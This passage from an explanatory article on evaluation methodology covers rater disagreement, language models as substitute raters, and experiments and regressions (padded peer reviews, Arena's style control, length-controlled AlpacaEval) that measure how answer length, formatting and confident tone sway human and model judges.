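| 3 raters, 400 questions, three labels each | 0.13 | 0.06 | 7% |
| 3 raters, 1,200 questions, one label each | 0.13 | 0.05 | 6% |
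| 30 raters, 40 questions, thirty labels each | 0.17 | 0.16 | 12% |
| 30 raters, 120 questions, ten labels each | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 30 raters, 1,200 questions, one label each | 0.06 | 0.05 | under 0.1% |

With three raters, tripling the number of questions barely reduces the error, because most of it comes from the raters' leanings. Resampling only the questions leaves out this source of error, so the estimated standard error is less than half its true size. Dividing the same 1,200 labels among 30 raters halves the error, provided they don't all label the same few questions.

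The last plan gives each question only one label, so the developers cannot measure agreement or see which questions divide people, though they could give a small subset of questions to several raters. The plan also suits only a plain average. A benchmark that compares a model with the range of opinion on each question would need many labels per question.

### Can a model pass as one more rater?

Developers who cannot afford more people may want to use a language model as an extra rater. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether replacing one person with GPT-4o mini changes a group's Krippendorff's alpha. The study used 100 films from MovieLens, a collection of viewers' ratings, and 100 political statements from PolitiFact that crowd workers had rated for truthfulness.

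They replaced each person in turn and calculated alpha on 300 bootstrap samples of 40 items, using the same samples for the original group. They then applied an equivalence test, which the model passes only if the data rule out both a fall and a rise in alpha larger than a set margin. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because failing to find a difference does not show that two things are the same. He and colleagues based the margin on the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people.

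| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He and colleagues attribute the failure to the knowledge and political judgement that fact-checking requires, and they note that the model avoided extreme ratings. But including the model did not lower average agreement on PolitiFact. The human raters agreed so little that even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well inside the average margin, so this test could barely distinguish a good rater from a random one.

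The test also counts every bootstrap sample as a new observation, so drawing more samples can lower the p-value without any new labels. On MovieLens, the p-value tended to fall as the number of samples rose.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, argue that an equivalence test can reject a model for raising agreement. Their own test limits only how much agreement may fall. It repeatedly resamples items, picks several human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. By default, for panels of three, the model passes if the data rule out a rise in disagreement (1 − alpha) of more than 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, the model may lower it to no less than 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

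An earlier method, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each person separately and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them. That requires the same people to label every item, which they did not do in 11 of Omar and colleagues' 20 datasets. The newer test doesn't need to know who gave each label, so it cannot account for a rater's consistent biases across items. Omar and colleagues advise using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Both of He and colleagues' datasets fall below that, though MovieLens does so only slightly.

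### A bias that the raters share

If raters prefer long answers, a judge model that also favours them will pass all these tests more easily, and hiring more raters will not remove the preference. In the budget example, suppose B writes longer answers and every rater gives it an extra 0.3 points for length. A is still 0.2 points better, but B is now expected to score 0.1 points higher. With 1,200 questions labelled once each, B would score higher 79% of the time with three raters and 95% of the time with 30. Redrawing the raters would not reveal the error, because every redrawn panel would have the same preference. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates sampling error and does not detect unrepresentative data.

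Real raters may share a preference only in part. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, each extra emoji was associated with a score 0.33 points higher from one rater, 0.09 higher from another and 0.02 lower from the third. Resampling raters accounts for these differences, but it cannot show whether the average increase of about 0.13 points arose because raters preferred more emojis or because the models that used more emojis wrote better summaries.

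## Experiments that change the length of a text

To test whether raters reward length itself, an experimenter can make a text longer without improving it and see whether its scores rise. However, it is difficult to change a text's length without changing anything else.

### Padded peer reviews

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of this kind at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and reported it in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*. They chose ten submitted papers, picked one review of each at random and wrote a longer version of it by hand, taking care to add nothing of value. They turned the headings of the review form into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers and copied in the paper's abstract. The mean length rose from 268 to 755 words.

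The preprint *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) prints two of the reviews in both the original and padded versions. One criticism begins with "Training efficiency" in the original and "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency" in the padded version.

The raters were 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference or overseen their reviews. None had seen the ten reviews before. Goldberg and colleagues randomly gave each rater either the original or the padded version of one review, together with the paper, and did not mention length. Each rater gave the review an overall score from 1 to 7 and rated their agreement with four statements about it from −2 to 2.

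The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73, a gap of 0.56 points. (The preprint's abstract gives the gap as "nearly 0.5 points", but the preprint reports the same means.) Raters were assigned to a version at random, so differences between raters are very unlikely to explain the gap.

The researchers also calculated a statistic, τ, that uses only the order of the scores. For each review, they compared every score for the padded version with every score for the original. A comparison counts as 1 if the padded version scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it scored lower, and τ is the average. Suppose three raters give the padded version 4, 4 and 5, and three others give the original 3, 4 and 5. The padded version scores higher in four of the nine comparisons, ties in three and scores lower in two, so τ is 5.5 / 9, or about 0.61.

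In the trial, about 23 raters scored each version of each review, which gives more than 500 comparisons per review. The statistic τ is the chance that a random rater of the padded version gives a higher score than a random rater of the original, with ties split evenly. It would be 0.5 if padding made no difference, but it was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.69. This does not mean that 64% of people prefer padded reviews, since nobody saw both versions.

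| Score | Scale | Gap between padded and original | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1 to 7 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Covers all required aspects | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gives constructive feedback | −2 to 2 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Supports its evaluations | −2 to 2 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Shows understanding of the paper | −2 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The rating form could partly explain the large gap for coverage. According to the form, a review with good coverage comments on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. The padding restated the reviewer's scores for such things in sentences, so a rater who followed the form literally could credit the padded version with more coverage. This explanation is weaker for the other three criteria, since repeating a claim doesn't support it any better. Raters may have taken the copied abstracts as evidence that the reviewer understood the paper.

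The gap was 0.39 points among people who had overseen reviews and 0.58 among ordinary reviewers. But the first group had only 124 people and the confidence intervals for τ overlap, so it is unclear whether length influenced them less.

The raters were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and nothing depended on their scores. They had also not handled the papers, and people who knew a paper well might have recognised the padding more easily. The confidence interval comes from resampling raters but not reviews, so it describes these ten reviews and could be too narrow for peer reviews in general. The trial also does not show how much a smaller increase in length would matter, because the padding nearly tripled the length.

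### The padding effect beside ordinary rater noise

The trial was part of a larger study in which 7,740 people, including the papers' authors, rated 9,870 reviews. Goldberg and colleagues used the full dataset to measure how noisy such ratings are, treating each score as the sum of the review's quality, the rater's severity and a remainder specific to that rating. The variance of quality was 0.58. For raters like those in the trial, the variance of severity was 0.44 times the variance of quality, and the variance of the remainder was 1.47 times the variance of quality.

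One such rating therefore has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 0.44 + 1.47), or 0.34. Reaching 0.8 would take eight raters per review.

Padding raised a review's expected score by 0.56 points, which is nearly three-quarters of the standard deviation of quality (√0.58, or 0.76). If quality is normally distributed, that would lift an average review above about 77% of the others. The comparison is rough, because "quality" in this model is whatever the raters agree on, which may already include a shared preference for longer reviews.

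Differences in severity, which Goldberg and colleagues call miscalibration, were larger among authors, at 0.78 times the variance of quality. The figure for people reviewing papers at NeurIPS 2014 was 0.19. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that miscalibration may be at least as great in rating reviews as in rating papers.

To measure disagreement, they took pairs of raters who had scored the same two reviews and counted how often the raters ranked the reviews in opposite orders. Excluding ties, this happened 28–32% of the time, depending on the criterion, compared with 50% for random scores. Reviewers of NeurIPS 2016 papers disagreed 25–30% of the time on the same measure. For overall scores, 29% of comparisons were ties, so two raters ranked a pair of reviews in the same order only about half the time.

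The researchers also tested whether raters weigh the four criteria differently. They fitted a single rule that predicts the overall score from the criterion scores, in which a higher criterion score never lowers the prediction. The raters' overall scores differed from the prediction by an average of 0.45 points. For reviews of papers, the figure was 0.40 after adjusting for the longer scale. The published version calls this *commensuration bias* but acknowledges that it could also result from differences between reviews that the four criteria don't capture.

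Authors had a much stronger bias towards favourable reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and one rejection. They used only pairs of similar length whose average scores from other raters were within a point of each other. Authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher, and τ was 0.82. Because the reviews were matched rather than randomly assigned, an author might occasionally be right about a fault that the other raters missed. But a gap this large makes authors a poor source of labels for reviews of their own work.

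### Reversing which legal answer is longer

In JUDGMENTBENCH, lawyers chose the answer of higher intended quality in 66.9% of pairwise comparisons. The answer of higher intended quality was also longer 99.3% of the time. The typical "excellent" answer was about twice as long as the "intermediate" one and 1.4 times as long as the "good" one.

The lawyers' preference for the higher-level answer barely changed with the difference in length, from 64% in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest differences in word count to 66% in the quarter with the largest. They may have responded to which answer was longer, regardless of how much longer, or to something else that differed between the levels.

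Yang and colleagues then reversed the lengths. They kept the excellent answer in each pair and had the same model rewrite the weaker one, with a target length of

target = 2 × length of excellent answer − length of weaker answer

If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target for the weaker one was 1,400, making it 400 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 400 words shorter. The researchers accepted the first complete answer that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent answer. Twelve of the original lawyers judged the new pairs, and their 300 choices could be matched with their earlier choices on the original pairs.

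| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer chosen, original lengths | Excellent answer chosen, reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). The lawyers no longer preferred the excellent answers, but there were so few lawyers that the final 43.7% is weak evidence that they came to prefer the weaker ones.

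Yang and colleagues estimated length's part in the original preference with a *symmetric model*. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that everything else about the pair has the same effect before and after the rewrite. In percentage points,

original win rate = 50 + Q + L

reversed win rate = 50 + Q − L

L is the part associated with length and Q is the rest. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Q, and adding them removes L:

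L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3

Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0

In the model, the difference in length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points of advantage over chance, or about 66%. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%. The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were equally long.

Yang and colleagues do not call the 66% a length bias. Good legal work often deals with exceptions and details, which take space, so lawyers who choose the longer answer may be choosing the better one. The rewrite also changed more than the number of words, because a model told to write 1,400 words instead of 600 will probably add some analysis, which may be useful in part.

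The estimate is sensitive to such changes. Suppose the added analysis improved the weaker answers enough to take 10 points off the excellent answers' win rate by itself. Length alone would account for (26.7 − 10) / 2, or 8.3 points, which is 41% of the original advantage. If the instruction to write more had instead made the weaker answers worse, adding 10 points to that win rate, length's share would be 90%. The lawyers' choices are consistent with either case.

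The symmetry assumption is also doubtful. An excellent answer that was twice as long as its original rival was then paired with a new rival only 1.5 times its own length. If lawyers respond to relative length, length had a weaker effect in the reversed pairs than in the originals, and the model underestimates L.

### What each design can tell a benchmark developer

Padding raised τ 14 points above chance in the NeurIPS trial, and the length component in the legal test was 13 points. The two figures are similar by coincidence, because the studies measured different things. In the NeurIPS trial, different people scored the two versions, so differences in their severity added noise and pulled τ towards 0.5. The lawyers saw both answers together, which removes differences in severity but also makes it easier to notice that a longer text adds nothing.

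The padding trial is better evidence of bias because the researchers controlled what they added. If anything, the repetition made the reviews more tiresome to read, in which case the raters' preference for length outweighed a real fault. The trial's weakness is that few models pad their answers this crudely.

The legal test is closer to what happens on a benchmark, where the model that writes longer answers usually also includes more information. The ranking of answers in this test depended heavily on length and whatever came with it. To find out whether the lawyers were wrong to be influenced by these differences, a developer would need to measure separately what the extra words contributed.

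### Short answers, grammatical errors and factual errors

Length can also compete with accuracy in raters' judgments. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in six ways, each at about 100 words and again at about 50. Some answers were correct, some contained planted factual errors, and some imitated the spelling or grammar of a person learning English. One answer with major errors, to a question about stress, recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

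One study had 377 crowd workers compare pairs of answers, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judge a sample of 200 comparisons. It converted their choices to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

| Answer | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
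| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| No factual errors, poor grammar | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowd workers rated a correct answer 121 points lower when its length was halved, but only 66 points lower when three major factual errors were added. A long answer with major errors would therefore be expected to beat a short correct one 58% of the time. Experts took off 270 points for the errors and 133 for the shorter length, so the long answer with errors would be expected to win only 31% of the time. Crowd workers also rated answers with poor grammar about as low as answers with major factual errors, whereas experts rated the answers with poor grammar much higher.

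The preference for 100-word answers over 50-word ones may be reasonable, because the longer answers had room for more advice. The crowd's tolerance of factual errors is harder to defend. The expert ratings are less precise, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons.

Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 a better judge of accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' judgements. In the NeurIPS trial, padding raised the scores on every criterion. Asking about a specific quality therefore does not guarantee that raters will judge it separately.

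### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) changed the tone of answers instead of their length. The researchers gave five language models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then looked for errors in the answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers themselves carefully checked 300 of the answers to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

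| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The cautious answers contained the fewest errors, but the crowd workers reported the most errors in them. They reported the fewest in the authoritative answers, which actually contained the most. A benchmark that used these labels to compare models on accuracy could favour the model whose answers sounded most confident.

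Technical language did not have the same effect. Crowd workers reported errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those written in complex ones, but the difference was not significant. The researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6% respectively, so here both groups reported more errors in the answers written in simple words.

The researchers' rates come from roughly 60 answers per instruction, so each is based on 15 errors or fewer. The researchers also acknowledge that they are not neutral raters of their own experiment. The instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. These changes can explain why the cautious answers had fewer real errors, but not why crowd workers reported more errors in them.

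A likely reason is that raters form a general impression of an answer and let it affect their other ratings. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues showed raters answers that belonged to a different question. The raters reported more factual errors in these answers, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question.

In the same study, raters gave longer answers higher overall scores until repetition became a problem. The padded peer reviews scored higher even though they were full of repetition, perhaps because readers skim a long technical review but easily notice repetition in a short answer. But Hosking and colleagues did not vary length deliberately, so the longer answers may also have been better in other ways.

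### Keeping quality fixed

Translation makes it easier to vary length alone, because the source text determines what the translation should contain. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, used this to test whether automatic metrics favour shorter or longer translations. They built their pairs as follows:

1. A language model rephrased each translated passage five times, with instructions to preserve accuracy and fluency.
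2. An automatic metric compared the versions with a professional translation, and the researchers took the two with the best scores.
3. They discarded the pair if the two scores were almost identical, which suggested near-duplicates, or more than one point apart, which suggested a difference in quality.
4. Two professional bilingual raters independently judged the remaining pairs without being told which version was meant to be the shorter. The researchers kept a pair only if both raters found the versions equally good.

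The human check removed 92 of 1,851 pairs. On the remaining pairs, an unbiased metric should choose the shorter version half the time. For translations out of English, MetricX-24, a metric trained on human ratings, chose it 56% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, chose it 41% of the time.

A similar procedure would improve tests of human raters, but it cannot prove that they are unbiased. If both bilingual raters slightly prefer longer text, they will call two versions equal when the shorter one is a little better, so the pairs will match in perceived rather than actual quality. Requiring equal quality also limits how much the lengths can differ. In about 60% of the pairs, the longer version had at most 20 more tokens (words or pieces of words), although the passages ran to hundreds of tokens. The padded peer reviews, by comparison, were nearly three times as long as the originals.

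The way a text is lengthened can even reverse the apparent bias. Zhang and colleagues also lengthened passages by adding sentences with correct translations. All six metrics they tested scored five-segment passages lower than single-segment ones, including judge models that had shown little preference between shorter and longer versions of the same content. Studies that report a length effect therefore need to describe what text was added.

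Measuring content separately can help show whether people prefer longer texts for their extra detail. In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), a study of image descriptions, the researchers asked people which descriptions they preferred and, in a second experiment, how specific the descriptions were. If people prefer a longer description that is no more specific, extra detail is unlikely to explain their preference.

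*Judging the Judges* (2026) combines two kinds of length change to test judge models. In 50 pairs, the longer answer is an expansion that adds elaboration but no new facts. In another 25, the shorter answer is a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge biased towards length will choose the longer text in both sets, whereas a judge that responds to quality will choose the complete answers but not the expansions. The cut answers also help detect a bias against long texts, since a judge with that bias would do well on the expansions but wrongly reject the complete answers.

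## Statistical adjustment of votes for length and style

Testing the effect of length by experiment requires new texts and labels. A developer who already has a large collection of votes can instead estimate how strongly length is associated with winning and subtract that from each model's score. However, nobody assigned the lengths at random, so the estimate may not separate raters' preference for length from the value of what long answers contain.

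### How Arena's style control works

The best-known example is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which fits the Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes between two anonymous answers. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced *style control* in *Does style matter?* (2024). It works as follows:

1. For each vote, count four features of both answers: tokens, headings, list items and pieces of bold text.
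2. Express each difference as a share of the two answers' total, (A − B) / (A + B). An extra 20 tokens gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500.
3. Normalise the four differences so that their effects can be compared.
4. Add them to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate everything together.

If P is the probability that A beats B, and u and v are the models' strengths on the logarithmic scale, the extended model is

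log(P / (1 − P)) = u − v + g₁ × length + g₂ × lists + g₃ × headings + g₄ × bold

Each g is a coefficient estimated from the votes. Without the last four terms, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The fit can separate strength from length because it gives each model one strength across all its votes, while the length of the model's answers varies. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the fit attributes that difference to length. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

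LMSYS fitted the model with all four terms, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one normalised unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes when the two models are equally strong. An answer one standard deviation higher in its use of lists would win 51%.

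The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the model, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long. When a feature is missing from the model, the coefficient of a related feature includes part of its effect. The length coefficient could be too high for the same reason, since the model has no term for how much useful material an answer contains.

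### Which ranks changed

The table shows some of the changes in LMSYS's overall ranking.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

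Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the adjustment and fell well below Claude after it. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but the model stayed sixth overall and only moved from fourth to third on hard prompts.

Controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length alone, although length had by far the largest coefficient. A model's adjustment depends on how unusual its answers are as well as on the coefficient. In the formatting-only fit, the formatting terms also capture some of the effect of length.

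Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar result with different voters on a second site, a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare their current model's answer with another model's. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw figures also include any difference in quality between models that write longer answers and models that write shorter ones.

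Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Both Gemini models tended to write long answers. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, because OpenAI's API often returned its answers as plain text. Whether a ranking should adjust for this depends on its purpose. A developer choosing a model for a product can add formatting, but a person reading the plain text gets a worse answer.

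### How Arena ranks models now

Arena still uses this approach. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley–Terry ranking with additional features for style control, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without the adjustment.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that since July 2025 the site has given less weight to votes from pairings that appear often, in order to treat new models with few votes fairly. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In August 2025 Arena also made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search, after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. One length coefficient may therefore not suit every kind of question, even within a single leaderboard.

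In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from the 10% of one-model chats that it had been turning into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias. The term for position is easier to defend than the one for length, because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its content.

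Arena now gives each model a unique rank, alongside a range showing the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. That range accounts for chance variation in the votes but not for the choice of style features, which can move a model further. For example, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* proposes adding emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

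### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Arena's designers followed an earlier method, which Yann Dubois and colleagues published in 2024 as *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version, labels the comparisons, so the method corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers and not that of human raters.

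For each model, the regression predicts the judge's choice from three things:

log(P / (1 − P)) = strength + w × tanh(length difference / s) + instruction

P is now the probability that the judge prefers the model to the baseline, and strength is how much stronger the model is than the baseline. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one than for the other. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and w is estimated separately for each model, whereas Arena uses one length coefficient for all models.

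The function tanh flattens out for large values. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a length term of 0.76 × w, and one three standard deviations longer gets 0.995 × w, so further padding makes almost no difference. Unlike Arena's formula, this one treats a 20-token difference the same whether the answers have 520 and 500 tokens or 40 and 20.

The adjusted score is a *counterfactual*, a prediction of the win rate if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. After the fit, the program sets the length term to zero and calculates the win rate. Suppose a model has a strength of 0.2 and a length weight w of 0.8, and always writes answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Leaving out the instruction term, its log-odds of winning are 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, a win rate of 69%. At equal length, the log-odds are 0.2 and the win rate is 55%.

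Dubois and colleagues compared the scores with Chatbot Arena's and found that the adjustment raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Both figures are for the models and judge of early 2024. Arena did not yet adjust its own votes for style, so longer answers also helped models in the human ranking. The improvement therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than Arena's voters did, but the adjusted ranking may still have reflected a length bias that the judge and voters shared.

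### Splitting the pairs by length

A simpler check, which needs no regression, is to see whether raters still prefer the favoured model's text in the pairs where it is not the longer one.

*SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to a training method that makes language models write more grammatical text in Nordic languages. Native speakers saw the start of a sentence and two continuations in random order, one from the original model and one from the trained model. The training reward depended partly on how deeply nested a sentence's grammar was, which could have taught the model to write longer text. The trained model's continuations averaged 16.4 words against the original model's 12.8 in Icelandic, and 13.0 against 10.2 in Danish.

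| Language | Pairs | Number of pairs | Trained model preferred, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | Trained model's text longer | 29 | 78% |
| Icelandic | Trained model's text not longer | 19 | 77% |
| Danish | Trained model's text longer | 28 | 66% |
| Danish | Trained model's text not longer | 14 | 76% |

In both languages, raters still preferred the trained model's text in pairs where it was not longer, so length bias cannot easily explain the preference. In Danish, the trained model did better on those pairs, which is the opposite of what length bias would produce.

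But this rests on 14 pairs in Danish and 19 in the other language. Each Danish pair had five judgements, making 51 in total after excluding ties. If those judgements were independent, the margin of error on the 76% would be about 12 percentage points either way. If the raters of each pair always agreed, it would be about 22 points. The actual margin is probably closer to 12 points, because the Danish raters agreed little (alpha was 0.12), but even then the difference between 66% and 76% could easily be due to chance.

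Splitting the pairs also doesn't make the two groups comparable. A weak model may write a long continuation because it repeats itself, so the pairs where it wrote more may be the ones where it wrote badly. And a difference of three words in a sentence reveals little about how raters respond when one chatbot answer is several paragraphs longer than the other.

The check would leave hardly any pairs in some datasets. In JUDGMENTBENCH, it would keep only about 11 of the lawyers' 1,530 choices, because the answer of higher intended quality was nearly always the longer one. A regression would still produce an adjusted win rate, but almost entirely by extrapolating beyond the data. Counting the pairs on each side of the split is therefore worthwhile even for a developer who plans to use a regression.

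### An adjustment that reverses a ranking

Suppose users vote 1,000 times between models A and B. A usually writes more.

| Longer answer | Votes | A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| B's | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| All votes | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |

A wins 55% of the votes and ranks first. To adjust for length, let the length term be +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. The log-odds of a 60% win rate are 0.41 and those of a 35% win rate are −0.62, so

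u − v + g = 0.41

u − v − g = −0.62

Adding the equations gives u − v = −0.11, and subtracting them gives g = 0.51. At equal length, A would be expected to win 47% of the votes, which puts B in first place. A had been ahead because it wrote the longer answer four times as often as B.

Which ranking is right depends on whether A's extra text is padding or useful explanation, and the arithmetic cannot settle that.

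### When length carries content

The main objection to style control is that it can remove part of the quality it is supposed to isolate. The argument fits in a small diagram, in which an arrow means "affects":

content → vote

content → length → vote

A fuller answer wins votes for its content, but it is also longer, and voters may reward the length itself. Style control is meant to remove only this effect of length. But Arena's regression accounts for each model's average strength, not for the content of individual answers. When a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the length coefficient therefore includes the effect of the better content, and subtracting it penalises the model for being thorough.

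LMSYS acknowledges that some changes can make an answer both longer and better, such as writing out the steps when a question calls for reasoning. It describes style control as observational and says it hopes to run randomised trials.

In a similar case, Scale AI's users preferred answers that took longer to load, so Scale AI added a term for loading time. With that control alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But reasoning also causes the delay, and in direct comparisons between versions of the same Claude models, the reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts. The loading-time term may therefore have removed some of the benefit of reasoning as well as the users' bias toward slow answers.

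Leaving votes unadjusted also requires an assumption, that the whole effect of length comes from content. The padded peer reviews contradict this, since they scored higher although they contained nothing new. The reasonable position is somewhere between the two rankings. Suppose that, in the example above, a part c of the 0.51 length effect reflects useful content and the rest is bias. Removing only the bias leaves A with log-odds of −0.11 + c when its answer is longer and −0.11 − c when it is shorter. A's answer is longer in 80% of votes, so A ties with B when c is about 0.18, or about 35% of the length effect. A is the better model only if content accounts for more than that.

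A developer can then ask whether a share of 35% is plausible, which is easier than determining how much of the effect is bias. The answer makes no difference to the place of ChatGPT-4o, which came first in Arena's 2024 ranking under every form of control, but Grok-2 mini's place depends heavily on it. Publishing both rankings, as Arena does, lets readers see which models' places depend on the adjustment. However, the true ranking need not lie between the two. If voters found long answers tiresome but valued their content, even the unadjusted votes would underrate a thorough model.

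Another approach is to measure the content. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Bias After Another* that a simple spurious correlation does not explain length bias well. They cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who split a response's appeal into its desirability and the amount of information it carries. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, which an answer can have at any length. The amount of information usually grows with length, but padding adds none.

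If the information in each answer were measured separately, the regression could include that measure alongside length. The length coefficient would then reflect how much voters favor extra words that add no information, and the adjustment would remove only that effect. In the example, this would mean estimating c instead of guessing it. Such a measure is hard to get because people or a judge model rating how informative each answer is may have the same bias toward length. Raters of the padded reviews also gave them higher marks for coverage. More information is also not always better, such as when a user asks a yes-or-no question.

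Fein and colleagues also show that a correction for length can go too far. They studied *reward models*, which are trained to predict human preferences and then used to train chatbots. For a set of school mathematics problems, they collected wrong answers averaging 184 words, correct answers averaging 171, and wordier versions of the correct answers averaging 477. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both versions. An older model did so much more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove a bias toward long answers, did so less often when it was wordy, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

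These are models, not human voters, and their bias came from training data instead of a regression, but the test would also work for an adjusted leaderboard. If a program can check the answers to some of the leaderboard's questions, the developer can see whether adjusting for length moves the ranking closer to or further from a ranking by accuracy on those questions.

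## Tests that hide, rewrite or regroup the text

Statistical adjustment only works for features that someone has thought to measure. A more general check is to hide the part of an item that a person would need to label it, and see whether a program, called a *partial-input baseline*, can still predict the label. If it does well, the remaining text contains clues to the label, and a high score on the benchmark is no longer good evidence that a model can do the task.

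### Language inference without the first sentence

The best-known case is natural language inference, where each item pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. For SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs, crowd workers read an image caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The later MultiNLI dataset took its premises from more varied sources, such as fiction and telephone conversations.

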